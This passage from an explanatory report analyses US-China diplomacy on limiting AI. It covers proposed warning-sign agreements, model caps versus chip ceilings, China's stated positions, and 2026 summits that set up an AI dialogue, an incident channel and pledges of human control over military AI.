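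Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries avoid the argument over shares by agreeing on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in how much AI research AI does by itself or an unusual jump in the use of chips. If the signs appeared, specified work would slow or stop until safeguards caught up. Such an agreement should be easier to sign because neither side has to accept a ratio in advance. But a pause or slowdown would hold each country at whatever share it had by then, so both would have a reason to build up chips first.

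### What China has said, and whether it would prefer a limit on models

Chinese leaders have endorsed control of AI in general terms. At a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account does not mention chips. China's 2025 global action plan for AI also calls for international cooperation on regulation, but neither this nor Xi's statement amounts to a position on ceilings.

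Less formal remarks suggest suspicion. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union had slowly built nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. This is a single remark by an unnamed person, but it fits Goldstein and Salib's claim that China fears an agreement that would lock in its weakness.

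A column in Jewish World Review argues that China already takes the risks of AI seriously, since Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. But the column says Chinese officials need assurance that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China may not feel it needs a deal. It puts the American lead in models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. The Plan A author replies that if China did catch up, the United States would want a deal more.

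A limit on models would suit China better in some ways. If the parties capped AI at the level of today's best American models, Chinese companies could reach the cap within months, whereas a freeze on chips would leave them at 9%. Inspectors could test many of the best Chinese models without visiting a laboratory, because their developers publish the weights, while American companies would have to open up models that they keep secret.

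But the United States would keep an advantage even if both countries had equal models. With eight times as many chips, American companies could run eight times as many copies, and they could train beyond the cap much faster if the agreement collapsed. A rule against publishing weights, such as Plan A's, would also mostly restrict Chinese companies. China would probably find a limit on models easier to sign, but it would be more vulnerable if the agreement failed. The best terms for China might combine a shared cap on models with equal chip ceilings high enough to let it keep building, but this would be a good deal for China only if the United States accepted losing its lead in chips.

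### Where diplomacy stands

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Trump and Xi took up AI again in 2026, during trade talks, and made some progress in easing the trade conflict at their May summit in Beijing. The United States had relaxed some chip controls, and China had suspended its controls on rare earths until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

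During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both agreements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, accused both governments and the AI industry of choosing ceremony over action. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

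According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen two days later that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI but not its military use, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI, but not how much computing power either country may have.

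No government appears to have proposed limits on chips or fabs as a mutual restraint. The existing limits are American controls on what China can buy or rent, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists them among the big disputes left open by the Trump-Xi meeting. Bessent said the H200 would remain the best Nvidia chip China could buy. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, warned before the September talks that important groups may not take up the idea of slowing AI until the US or Chinese government treats it as at least a possibility. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle their tariff truce.
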